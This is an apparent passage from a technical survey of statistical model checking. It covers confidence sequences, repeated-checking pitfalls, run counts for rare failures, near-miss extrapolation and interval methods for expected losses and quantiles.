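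If the requirement concerns a relation between two random runs, the simulator draws pairs of independent runs. Each pair gives one yes or no, and the ordinary test applies. Requirements that combine the probabilities of different events, such as "the sum of these two probabilities exceeds 0.9", are harder. The unknown is a point (p₁, p₂) in a square, a curve separates the points that meet the requirement from the rest, and the indifference region is a strip along that curve. Wang and colleagues state a geometric condition that identifies the two points on opposite sides of the strip that are hardest to tell apart. A test that separates these two also separates any other two points on opposite sides of the strip. The method gave the correct answer in all four security problems they tried, which included timing leaks in encryption and a cache replacement policy.

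Ahmadian and Torfah (2026) note in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* that statistical work on probabilistic hyperproperties has mostly adapted sequential ratio tests. They consider requirements that also involve a worst case, such as an attacker's chance of guessing a password with the best possible guess. A yes-or-no test does not fit a maximum over guesses, so they combine Hoeffding's inequality for the averages with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, for the worst case.

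### Why an ordinary interval fails under repeated checking

Many analysts want an estimate as well as a decision, and want to stop as soon as their interval is narrow enough. Suppose an analyst wants to report a 95% confidence interval from 0 to u, with u below 0.003. After every run, she computes the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound from the results so far and stops when it falls below 0.003. If p is slightly above 0.003, every interval she reports will exclude p.

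If the first 998 runs contain no failure, the bound drops below 0.003 and the analyst stops. When the true failure probability is 0.003, this happens just under 5% of the time, as intended. But if there is one failure, she continues, and stops at about run 1,580 if no second failure has occurred by then. This raises the total probability of a false report to 7.6%. A third opportunity, with two failures by about run 2,100, raises it to 9.4%. She can continue indefinitely, and each further opportunity raises it again.

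The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin published in 1924, describes the largest swings of a long random sequence. After n runs, the number of failures has expected value np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). As n grows, the number of failures repeatedly comes close to √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations from np, both above and below. An ordinary 95% interval allows for a distance of about 2 standard deviations, whatever n is. Since √(2 ln ln n) eventually exceeds any fixed number, the interval is certain to miss p at some point, and an analyst willing to keep simulating indefinitely will report a false bound with probability 1.

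However, √(2 ln ln n) grows extremely slowly. It passes 1.96, the multiplier for 95% confidence, at about 920 runs, and 2.58, the multiplier for 99%, only at about 10^12. An unsound tool can therefore produce reasonable results for years.

Kueffner and colleagues prove a general result about methods whose interval contains the observed share and narrows at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n. If p = 1/2 and the error probability is small enough, the chance that all of such a method's successive intervals contain p is zero. Okamoto's method is one of these, but for a single probability the width of its interval depends only on n, provided the analyst does not cut the interval off at 0 or 1. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough then means stopping at a fixed n, so the error bound still holds. Stopping on width can make the bound fail when the width depends on the results, as with Clopper–Pearson.

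### Fair games and Ville's inequality

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test already contains the remedy. If p is 0.001, the expected factor by which one more run multiplies R is

0.001 × (0.002/0.001) + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 0.002 + 0.998 = 1

The expected next value of R equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. This property makes R a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

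By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has probability at most 1/c of ever reaching a level c. The proof treats the martingale as a gambler's money in a fair game. She stops playing as soon as her money reaches c, or after n rounds if it has not. Because the game is fair, her expected money when she stops is still 1. Her money is never negative, and it is at least c if she reached that level, so the probability of reaching c within n rounds is at most 1/c. This bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for an endless game.

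To turn this into an interval, the analyst plays one such game against every possible value q of the failure probability. The game for q is fair if p equals q. She discards q once the money in its game reaches 1/δ, and the interval after n runs consists of the values she has not discarded. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever discarding the true p is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the series therefore contains p, so she may stop at any time and for any reason.

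Such a series is a confidence sequence, an idea that Darling and Robbins published in 1967. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains how it differs from an ordinary interval. An ordinary procedure gives an interval that contains p with 95% probability at each sample size taken separately, whereas the intervals in a confidence sequence all contain p simultaneously with 95% probability. The paper also discusses "asymptotic" confidence sequences, which correspond to the normal interval and, like it, are not sound.

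### Three ways to build a confidence sequence

The simplest method, which needs no martingale, is to decide in advance at which sample sizes to check the results and to divide the error probability δ among these looks. For example, the analyst might look after 100, 200, 400 runs and so on, and give the i-th look a share of 6/(π²i²), because these shares add up to 1. The chance that any look is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, and so at most δ. This works with any sound fixed-sample interval, but the analyst can stop only at a planned look.

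The shares of the error probability must not shrink too quickly when the looks are closely spaced. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the looks are evenly spaced and each gets, say, half the error probability of the one before, the worst-case width never shrinks to zero. The shares fall so quickly that they cancel the benefit of the extra runs.

Stitching fills the gaps by dividing the sample sizes into stretches, each for example twice as long as the one before, giving each stretch a share of δ, and using Ville's inequality to cover all the sample sizes within it. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) builds confidence sequences this way from the exponential moments that Okamoto's proof uses. The intervals narrow at the rate √(ln ln n / n), the best possible by the law of the iterated logarithm. *Near-Optimal Confidence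 Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) applies stitching to Bentkus's sharper inequality and uses the result to stop once the relative error is small enough.

In the betting approach, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed, the gambler stakes part of her money on each run. In the game against q, she multiplies her money by 1 + λ(X − q), where X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a stake she chooses before seeing the run. If p is q, the expected factor is 1. If p is larger than q and she bets on failures, her money tends to grow until she can discard q. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) connects this approach to game-theoretic probability, which builds probability theory on betting. For yes-or-no outcomes, each stake corresponds to a likelihood ratio like Wald's, with a guess u in place of 0.002. The betting form also works when X is a loss between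 0 and 1.

There are many ways to choose u. One is to average over all values between 0 and 1, giving them equal weight. After k failures in n runs, the game against q then holds

1 / ((n + 1) × P_q(k))

where P_q(k) is the binomial probability of exactly k failures if p is q. The analyst therefore keeps every q for which P_q(k) is above δ/(n + 1). The equal weighting looks like a Bayesian prior, but the guarantee does not depend on it. A poor prior makes the interval wider, while its coverage remains at least 1 − δ for every p.

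### What the freedom to stop costs

The table compares methods at 95% confidence after 12,800 runs, half of which failed. Each figure is the distance from the observed share to the end of the interval.

| Method | Half-width | When the analyst may look |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0087 | once, at a sample size fixed in advance |
| Okamoto | 0.012 | once, at a sample size fixed in advance |
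| Clopper–Pearson on a doubling grid | 0.015 | at 100, 200, 400 runs and so on |
| Martingale averaged over all u | 0.017 | after every run |
| Clopper–Pearson with δ divided over all runs | 0.028 | after every run |

The martingale's interval is about twice as wide as a fixed-sample Clopper–Pearson interval. When half the runs fail, a half-width of 0.01 takes about 40,400 runs with the martingale, compared with 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson.

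For rare failures, the martingale can need fewer runs than the fixed plan. The fixed plan's 9,701 runs are set for the worst case, and the analyst must carry out all of them. With the martingale she can stop once the interval is narrow enough, and if no run fails, it is 0.02 wide after about 450 runs. For this width, the fixed plan needs fewer runs when p is above about 0.06.

A confidence sequence can also replace Wald's test. The analyst stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, and needs no indifference region. For a limit of 0.0015, a true p of 0.001 and a 1% error probability, the martingale typically needs about 140,000 runs, almost ten times as many as Wald's test with an indifference region from 0.001 to 0.002. However, its error probability is at most 1% for every p, including those between 0.001 and 0.002. The test takes longer the closer p is to the limit, and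 will probably never stop if p equals the limit.

### Repeated checking in Markov decision processes

Repeated checking has caused the most trouble in work on Markov decision processes. These are Markov chains in which someone chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next step. The analyst wants to find the highest probability of reaching a goal under any strategy. Kueffner and colleagues assume that she knows which steps are possible but not their probabilities, so she has to estimate them from simulated runs.

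The analyst usually simulates some runs, computes a confidence interval for every transition probability, and calculates the lowest and highest goal probabilities compatible with those intervals. If the two are too far apart, she simulates more runs and repeats the calculations. Kueffner and colleagues found that six earlier papers used the full error probability again in every round. The proofs in those papers assumed that only the final round matters because the algorithm stops only once, but the results determine which round is final, as they do for the analyst who waits for a bound below 0.003.

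Their counterexample has two steps to the goal. If the analyst has hardly sampled one of them, its interval is still 0 to 1, and the interval for the goal probability runs from 0 to the upper limit of the other step. If the required width equals the true probability of that other step, the algorithm stops just as its interval becomes wrong. The example depends on this coincidence, and Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the existing programs, which use the very wide Hoeffding–Okamoto interval, reliably fail. The published guarantees therefore lack a proof, but nobody has shown that the programs' answers are wrong. Only one earlier method, from 2019, divided the error probability correctly, and its original code had a bug that undid this.

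Kueffner and colleagues divide the error probability among all state-action pairs at the start and give each pair its own confidence sequence. The bounds stay valid after every step, so the software can update them while sampling and direct new runs towards the actions that currently look best.

Their most effective method, the value test, uses a single game against each complete distribution over an action's successor states. Estimating the transition probabilities separately would mean dividing the error probability among them, so with 50 possible successors, each interval would get a fiftieth. Among the distributions it has not discarded, the value test finds those that give the lowest and highest expected value for the action. They prove that this search, which has 50 dimensions in the example, reduces to finding a single number by repeated halving. In experiments on single distributions,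 the value test was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals for the individual transitions, even though those intervals were valid only at one fixed sample size.

They then ran 20 methods on a set of standard benchmark models, with ten repetitions each. For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed, and they scored the method by the geometric mean of these ratios.

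| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Best version of the older loop, with the error probability divided correctly | 5.9 |
| Older loop with Hoeffding intervals and exponentially shrinking error shares | 22 |
| 2019 method, reimplemented | 50 |

The 50-fold saving in their abstract corresponds to the last row, which compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. The value test alone needed about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 method. The difference in statistics explains only part of this gap, because the method in the third row uses nearly the same statistics as the 2019 method but needed less than half as many samples. It checks its results at different times and chooses its samples differently. The value test needed 4.5 times fewer samples than the best repaired loop.

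The scores depend on some conventions. A method that ran out of its 120 seconds was assigned twice the sample count of the worst method, and all counts below 100 were treated as equal. The required precision was also loose for some models, including two models of wireless networks with permitted errors of 0.7 and 0.9, which are too large to give much information about a probability. The results still support using the value test when each simulated run is slow, as Kueffner and colleagues recommend. For fast simulations, they suggest a betting sequence that takes the variance into account, because it is faster to compute.

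## How many runs plain simulation needs when failures are rare

An absolute error of 0.01 is useless for a controller that fails once in a million runs. The analyst needs a small relative error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true failure probability p, divided by p. If p is one in a million, an estimate of 1.1 in a million has a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation runs the unchanged model n times independently and counts every run equally. The n needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p.

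### The cost of ten percent

The share of failures among n runs has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the typical relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, this is close to 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures are observed. By the normal approximation, a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence requires 1.96²/0.1², or about 384 expected failures, when p is small.

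| Failure probability p | Runs for 10% relative error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 3,457 |
| 0.01 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 384,000 |
| 0.000001 | 384 million |

On one processor, 384 million runs take four and a half days if each run takes a millisecond, or twelve years if each takes a second. Reducing the error to 1% would take a hundred times as long.

A million runs are too few to reliably estimate a failure probability p of one in a million. About 37% of such batches contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Another 37% contain exactly one and give the correct estimate. The other 26% contain two or more and overestimate p by a factor of at least two.

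### What clean runs can support

Often the analyst does not need an estimate, only assurance that p lies below some limit u. If p were u or more, the probability of n runs without a failure would be at most (1 − u)^n. She sets this equal to the error probability δ and solves for n:

n = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − u)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / u

For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.996, so n runs without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three million such runs support a bound of one in a million. In an example from UPPAAL's documentation, 30 successes in a row put the probability of success between 0.9 and 1.

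Okamoto's bound requires about 1.5 trillion runs to reach the same conclusion, 500,000 times as many. If p is one in a million, the probability that three million runs contain no failure is e^(−np), or 5%. Okamoto's bound limits the same probability only to e^(−2np²), which is 99.9994%. It is much looser because its formula assumes a variance of 1/4 per run, while the variance here is only about one in a million. After three million runs without a failure, Okamoto's bound can show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.0007.

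Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, because the chance that a system with failure probability u shows no failures is multiplied by 1 − u with each run. At a limit u of one in a million, 95% confidence takes 3.0 million clean runs, 99% takes 4.6 million, and 99.9% takes 6.9 million. Lowering the limit to one in ten million at the same confidence takes ten times as many runs.

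### Why a limit is cheaper than an estimate

Three million runs are less than a hundredth of the 384 million needed for the estimate. To certify a limit, the analyst only has to rule out values of p above u, and if p is far below u, she would expect failures at those values that do not occur. To estimate p within 10%, she has to distinguish it from values at which she would expect almost the same number of failures.

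The saving disappears when p is close to the limit. A controller whose failure probability is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. That low chance is appropriate because its p is not below the limit. But a controller ten times safer still fails the test in 26% of batches. The analyst can reduce that risk by planning more runs and allowing a few failures. The table uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence.

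| Failures allowed | Runs | Controller passes if p is half the limit | Controller passes if p is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% | over 99.9% |

She has to choose the row before simulating, because moving down a row after seeing a failure is a form of repeated checking.

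### Stopping after a set number of failures

No fixed number of runs can guarantee a given relative error for every p, because the number required depends on p. Wu and Kawai note in *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) that a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality could provide such a guarantee only with a known lower limit on p.

Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross found a way around this. Their rule fixes the number of failures, k, and continues simulating until the k-th failure occurs. If that takes T runs, the estimate is k/T. The wait for one failure has mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p. These are nearly equal when p is small, so the average of k waits has a relative error of about 1/√k whatever p is. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, gives their formula for k, for a relative error ε:

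k = 1 + (1 + ε) × 4(e − 2) × ln(2/δ)/ε², rounded up

For an error of 10% at 99% confidence, k is 1,676. About 663 failures should be enough under the normal approximation, so the proof requires about two and a half times as many.

Huber's *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) removed most of that waste with the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme, or GBAS. For every run, the computer also draws a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and adds it to a total, M. The runs stop at the k-th failure, and the estimate of p is (k − 1)/M. M has a gamma distribution in which p affects only the scale, so the ratio of the estimate to p has the same, known distribution for every p. The analyst can therefore compute exactly the smallest k that achieves a given relative error and confidence. For 10% error at 99% confidence, k is 661, which means 661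 million runs on average if p is one in a million.

The extra random numbers waste some runs when p is large. Huber's 2022 method avoids this waste by first making a rough estimate of p. At p = 0.9, with an error of 1% and an error probability of one in a million, it needs about 3.5 times fewer runs than GBAS. At p = 0.1, with an error of 10% at 99% confidence, it needs slightly more runs than GBAS, so it does not help with rare failures.

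An analyst who only wants the right order of magnitude can stop much sooner. With nine failures, the GBAS estimate is within a factor of two of p with probability 95.7%. If p is one in a million, this takes about nine million runs. Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Improved Sequential Stopping Rule for Monte Carlo Simulation*, proved similar guarantees for estimates that use the plain count of runs, for a range of factors and every p.

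These rules set no limit on the number of runs. If the controller cannot fail, the simulation never stops on its own, and an analyst who ends it after n runs without a failure is left with the bound of 3/n.

### No stopping rule avoids the factor 1/p

Any procedure that estimates every failure probability p within 10% at 95% confidence can distinguish a controller with p of 1 in a million from one with p of 1.25 in a million. With at least 95% probability, its estimate will be at most 1.1 in a million for the first controller and at least 1.125 in a million for the second, so its error rate is at most 5% in either case. Wald's sequential test needs the fewest runs on average of any test with those error rates, and it needs about 99 million when p is one in a million. The procedure must therefore also need at least 99 million runs on average at that p.

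Dagum and his co-authors used Wald's test to prove a general lower bound for outcomes between 0 and 1. As Jones (2017) states it in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, the expected number of samples is at least a constant times

ln(2/δ) × max(variance, ε × mean) / (ε × mean)²

For a rare failure, the variance and the mean are both about p, so this is ln(2/δ)/(ε²p). Their second algorithm estimates the variance before choosing the final sample size, and the number of runs it needs stays within a constant factor of the bound. It saves many runs when outcomes vary little around their mean, but none when failures are rare, because yes-or-no outcomes have the largest variance possible for their mean. Budde and colleagues name AdaSelect and EBStop as later sequential methods for relative error, and both also work for outcomes between known limits.

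Later work established the constants. Huber (2017), in *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables*, gives a lower bound of about 2c² ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, where c is a known limit on the ratio of a sample's standard deviation to its mean, and a scheme that matches it to leading order. For yes-or-no runs, c² is at least about 1/p. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) used mean square error instead. They showed that the expected number of runs multiplied by p cannot stay below about 1/ε² as p approaches zero, and that stopping at a set number of failures achieves this. These limits apply to any method that uses only yes-or-no results from runs of the unchanged model. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting avoid them by changing what the computer simulates.

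### Intervals from a handful of failures

Changing the simulation is difficult for complicated systems such as self-driving cars, so *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) examines what an analyst can conclude from counting failures in unmodified runs. Bai and Lam set p to one in a million and simulated many batches of 5 million to 100 million runs. The table shows how often each 95% interval contained p. The last column gives the Clopper–Pearson interval, in multiples of the observed share of failures, when exactly the expected number of failures occurs.

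| Expected failures | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 0.32 to 2.33 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 0.67 to 1.43 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 0.74 to 1.32 |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 0.81 to 1.22 |

When the normal interval misses p, it usually lies below it, which understates the danger. With five expected failures, about one batch in eight contains two or fewer, and the whole interval then lies below p. Wilson's interval does well in this table, but its coverage drops when the expected number of failures is well below one, as in the earlier example with 50 runs. It then misses by lying entirely above p, which is the safer error because it overstates the danger.

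The half-width of all these intervals, relative to the observed share, shrinks like one over the square root of the number of failures. Bai and Lam also compared the normal interval's upper end with that of a wider interval whose coverage they could prove. The gap between the two upper ends shrinks faster, like one over the number of failures, so a sound upper bound adds little width once the analyst has seen a few dozen failures.

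A common rule of thumb is to trust the normal interval after about 30 failures. Bai and Lam point out that this is circular, because inferring from 30 observed failures that about 30 were expected already relies on the kind of approximation in question. They also tested simulating until the 30th failure, which gave coverage of 95.1% for the normal interval and 94.6% for Wilson's. They consider the normal interval reliable in this case, though not guaranteed.

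When the analyst stopped at the fifth failure instead, Wilson's coverage was 92.5% and the normal interval's was 95.7%. The normal interval is less reliable than its coverage suggests, because nearly all of its misses are upper ends that are too low. These occur in 4.3% of batches, but a two-sided 95% interval should allow only 2.5%. Bai and Lam, like Budde and colleagues, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval to anyone who needs the stated confidence, but suggest Wilson's otherwise. An analyst who stops at a set number of failures must compute the exact interval from the distribution of the number of runs.

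### Extrapolating from near-misses

Near-misses are much more common than failures, so one might try to learn about failures from them. Suppose the simulator records how close the robot came to the janitor in each run. In 100,000 runs, the robot never hit him but came within one metre in 100 of them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, can be used to extrapolate from those 100 distances to a distance of zero, which is a collision.

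Its central theorem concerns the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold. Here the excess is how far inside the one-metre line the robot came, and a collision is an excess of one metre. For a wide class of distributions, as the threshold moves towards the extreme end, the excesses come closer and closer to a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions:

P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

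The scale σ is a length, and the shape ξ determines how the tail falls. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail falls more slowly than this, and if ξ is negative, it reaches zero at σ/|ξ|.

Suppose that the analyst fits the curve to the 100 near-misses and finds σ = 0.2 metres. The estimated collision probability then depends strongly on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Estimated collision probability per run |
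|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 in a million |
| 0 | 6.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 17 in a million |
| 0.2 | 31 in a million |

With 100 near-misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so these rows can hardly be told apart from the data. A real fit adjusts σ along with ξ, which offsets part of the spread. If the best fit is ξ = 0, the usual approximations put the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure probability at about 30 in a million. The rule of three gives the same limit for 100,000 runs without a failure, with no assumption about the tail.

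The fit also assumes that the threshold is extreme enough for the limiting curve to hold, and that the same curve continues all the way to the collision. Near-misses alone cannot confirm either assumption. The second is false when failures and near-misses have different causes. The robot hits the janitor only when its sensor misses him. If a working sensor always stops it 20 centimetres short, the recorded distances will pile up just above 20 centimetres, and a good fit will have a negative ξ and a tail that ends there. The analyst will conclude that collisions are impossible, although p is one in a million.

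Traffic researchers use this method because crashes on any given road are rare. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews several recent applications to recordings from drones, roadside cameras and the sensors of self-driving cars. A common measure of how close two vehicles are to crashing is the time to collision, the number of seconds until they would collide if neither changed course. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the resulting collision probabilities depends heavily on which measure the analyst picks. The only significant threat to validity it identifies is that the theory's mathematical conditions, on which the whole extrapolation depends, may not hold.

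*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) shows how hard that is to check. The study fits a related extreme-value model to near-misses along urban road corridors to estimate crash risk. The available crash records could not be matched to individual predictions, so the study tested the model on near-misses left out of the fit. The model was more reliable at identifying severe near-misses between vehicles than those between a vehicle and a kerb or median, and its tail may be too sensitive in the most extreme conditions. Even a perfect result on this test would confirm the fitted curve only within the range of the near-miss data, and crashes fall outside that range.

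Unlike the road researchers, an analyst with a simulator can check the curve by fitting it to 100,000 runs and then simulating ten million more to see whether collisions occur as often as it predicts. If none occur, the ten million runs alone give an upper bound of 0.3 in a million on the collision probability, so she no longer needs the curve.

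## Expected losses, quantiles and tail averages

An analyst who cares about how severe failures are has to bound the expected loss, which is the average loss per run under the model. Verification researchers usually call it an expected reward, even when it measures a loss. The main obstacle is that severe accidents can be too rare to appear in the sample.

### A 95% interval with 39% coverage

Budde and colleagues simulated a chain whose loss is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is 1. They computed a 95% normal interval from each batch of 500 runs, and only about 39% of these intervals contained the true mean.

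The other 61% of batches contain no costly run, since 0.999^500 is about 0.61, and their interval is the single point 0. Coverage improves slowly with more runs and is still about 80% at 3,000. About 5% of those larger batches contain no costly run, and another 15% contain exactly one, so their interval ends at 0.987, just below the true mean.

The normal interval did much better on 44 instances of standard benchmark models. With 1,000 runs per batch, its coverage averaged 94.6% and never fell below 90.8%, which suggests that few of these models have a rare outcome that dominates the mean. Good coverage on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the interval would work for a model of accidents.

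### Why no method works for unlimited losses

In 1956 Bahadur and Savage proved that no sampling method can give a useful interval with guaranteed coverage for the mean of an arbitrary distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof that compares two nearly identical distributions.

Suppose that model A has an expected loss of 1. Model B behaves the same way, except that one run in a billion causes a loss of a trillion, which raises its expected loss to about 1,001. A batch of 1,000 runs includes this extra loss with a probability of at most one in a million, so the analyst almost always gets the same data from both models. If her 95% interval is sound, it contains 1,001 in at least 95% of batches from B, and therefore in at least 94.9999% of batches from A. Making the extra loss rarer and larger brings this bound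 as close to 95% as desired, and the same argument works for any value larger than 1,001. The interval for A must therefore have an infinite upper end in at least 95% of batches.

*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states the result for tests. If a test wrongly rejects a limit on the mean at most 5% of the time, it also rejects the limit at most 5% of the time when the limit is false. The test is therefore no better at detecting a false limit than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

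A finite model does not solve the problem by itself. Budde and colleagues point out that for any such distribution with finitely many outcomes, one can build a finite Markov chain whose loss has that distribution. The loss in that chain has a maximum, but the analyst has to know what it is.

### Where a maximum comes from

If every loss lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval around the average, with half-width

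(b − a) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For the two-outcome chain, with b = 1,000 and 500 runs, this is 60.7. If a batch has no costly run, the interval runs from 0 to 60.7, which contains the mean of 1 but is too wide to be very informative.

The time limit often determines the maximum total loss. A run of c steps visits c + 1 states, counting the starting state, so its total loss is at most c + 1 times the largest loss in any one state. Tools can usually read that largest loss from the model's source text. If the robot can do at most 5 units of damage per state, a run of 1,000 steps can do at most 5,005. Hardly any run comes near that maximum, but the width of Hoeffding's interval grows in proportion to it.

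Limits on moments, which are averages of powers of the loss, also avoid the impossibility. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses them to construct sound intervals for losses without a maximum. Here too, the analyst has to know the limits beforehand, because the sample cannot confirm them.

### A band around the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, concerns the distribution function, which gives for each x the probability that a run's loss is at most x. The empirical distribution function gives the share of simulated runs for which this is true. At any single x, Okamoto's bound limits the distance between the two. DKW provides the same limit for all x at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays everywhere within

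Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the empirical one. With 738 runs and 95% confidence, Δ is 0.05.

The analyst then finds the distributions inside this band with the smallest and largest means. She gets the smallest mean by replacing the largest 5% of the runs' losses with a, and the largest mean by replacing the smallest 5% with b.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 100, and half of 738 runs lose 4 while the other half lose 8. The average is 6. Changing 5% of the runs from 8 to 0 lowers the average by 0.4, and changing 5% from 4 to 100 raises it by 4.8, so the interval is 5.6 to 10.8. Hoeffding's interval for the same runs is 1 to 11.

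Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be as little as half as wide. On their 44 benchmark instances, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's interval was on average 1.72 times as wide as DKW's. They recommend DKW when the user fixes the number of runs. When the user fixes the error instead, planning for the worst case makes the two methods equivalent, so they recommend Hoeffding because it is simpler.

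Most of DKW's advantage was at the lower end of the interval. If most runs have zero loss, as with accidents, the lowest 5% of losses are already at the minimum, so the upper end is exactly Hoeffding's. A newer method, the nonparametric likelihood ratio, does better. The last column of the table gives its interval, with 2.5% error on each side.

| Losses in 738 runs | Average | Hoeffding | DKW | Likelihood ratio |
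|---|---|---|---|---|
| 369 lose 4, 369 lose 8 | 6 | 1 to 11 | 5.6 to 10.8 | 5.8 to 6.5 |
| 735 lose 0, 3 lose 40 | 0.16 | 0 to 5.2 | 0 to 5.2 | 0.02 to 0.7 |

This method resembles the betting games used for confidence sequences, but it uses the same stake for every run. The analyst chooses the stake that would have won the most money after seeing the results, and Ville's inequality does not cover a stake chosen this way. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that the method was sound, and in 2026 Zhu and Duchi proved it, as did another group independently. The method gives lower bounds for quantities that are never negative, so to get an upper bound on a loss, the analyst applies it to the maximum loss minus the actual loss.

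Zhu and Duchi also extend the Clopper–Pearson test from yes-or-no outcomes to any non-negative quantity. They prove that the analyst may use whichever of the two tests gives the tighter bound without dividing the error probability between them. In their experiments, this combination was substantially more powerful than DKW-type bands and betting methods. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) reports similar gains for a related interval, especially when the losses vary little. These methods are therefore better than DKW for bounding rare harm, unless the analyst also needs bounds on other features of the distribution.

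### Lower bounds that converge without a maximum

Some losses have no maximum. For example, suppose a robot reaches its charger with probability one half at each step, and loses one unit per step, including the step on which it arrives. Its expected loss is 2, but the loss in a single run can be any positive whole number v, with probability (1/2)^v. Losses also have no maximum in any model where a run can repeat a loop that adds to the loss any number of times.

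The DKW calculation still gives a lower bound on the expected loss, but not an upper bound. Because losses are never negative, the analyst can set the largest Δ share of them to zero and average over all runs. For the charger model, this gives a lower bound of about 1.69 with 738 runs and about 1.98 with a million.

Budde and colleagues call such bounds "limit-PAC" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). At every sample size, the bound lies below the true mean with at least the stated confidence. For any tolerance ε, there is also some sample size from which the bound lies both below the mean and within ε of it, again with that confidence. The analyst does not know that sample size, so she cannot tell how close the bound is to the mean. On the 44 benchmark instances, ten times as many runs reduced the distance to the true mean by a factor of 2.6 on average.

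Convergence can be very slow when the loss is rare and severe. In the two-outcome chain, the lower bound stays near zero until Δ falls below 0.001. This takes about 1.8 million runs, even though a typical batch of that size contains about 1,800 runs with the severe loss.

There is no matching upper bound, because the upper calculation assigns a Δ share of the runs to the maximum loss, and without a maximum those runs could lose any amount. Knowledge of the model's structure can help in theory. Budde and colleagues use limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the loss per state to derive a length beyond which longer runs contribute almost nothing to the mean. However, for a chain with five states, a smallest probability of 0.05 and an error of 1, that length is more than 500 million steps.

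This is a problem for anyone concerned with harm, who needs the upper bound, because a lower bound can show that a controller is too dangerous but never that it is safe enough. The analyst can instead cap every loss at, say, 100, and bound both the average capped loss and the probability that a run's loss exceeds 100. Both bounds are sound, but neither limits how far above 100 a loss may go.

### Quantiles

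*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the DKW band to bound other summaries of the loss. The 0.99-quantile, also called the value at risk, is the smallest loss that at least 99% of runs do not exceed. It lies between the points where the band's two edges reach 0.99.

The DKW upper bound on the 99% quantile does not require a known maximum loss, because a quantile does not depend on how large the worst losses are. It does require Δ to be at most 0.01, which takes 18,445 runs at 95% confidence. An analyst who wants only an upper bound on this quantile can simulate 299 runs and report the largest loss, because the chance that all 299 losses fall below the quantile is at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The extra runs for DKW are worthwhile if she also wants other quantiles, the mean and the tail average, since a single band covers them all without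 splitting the error probability among them.

Quantile bounds may fail to converge when losses are discrete. If a run loses 1 or 2 with equal probability, the 0.5-quantile is 1. An upper bound must allow for the possibility that the probability of losing 1 is slightly below one half, so it will be 2 however many runs there are.

The band's guarantee also holds for only one look at each sample. To allow repeated looks, the 2025 paper defines stages at n, 4n, 9n runs and so on, and halves the error probability at each stage. This is sound, but the band then narrows only with the fourth root of the number of runs instead of the square root. The doubling grid used for confidence sequences avoids most of this slowdown.

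### The average of the worst cases

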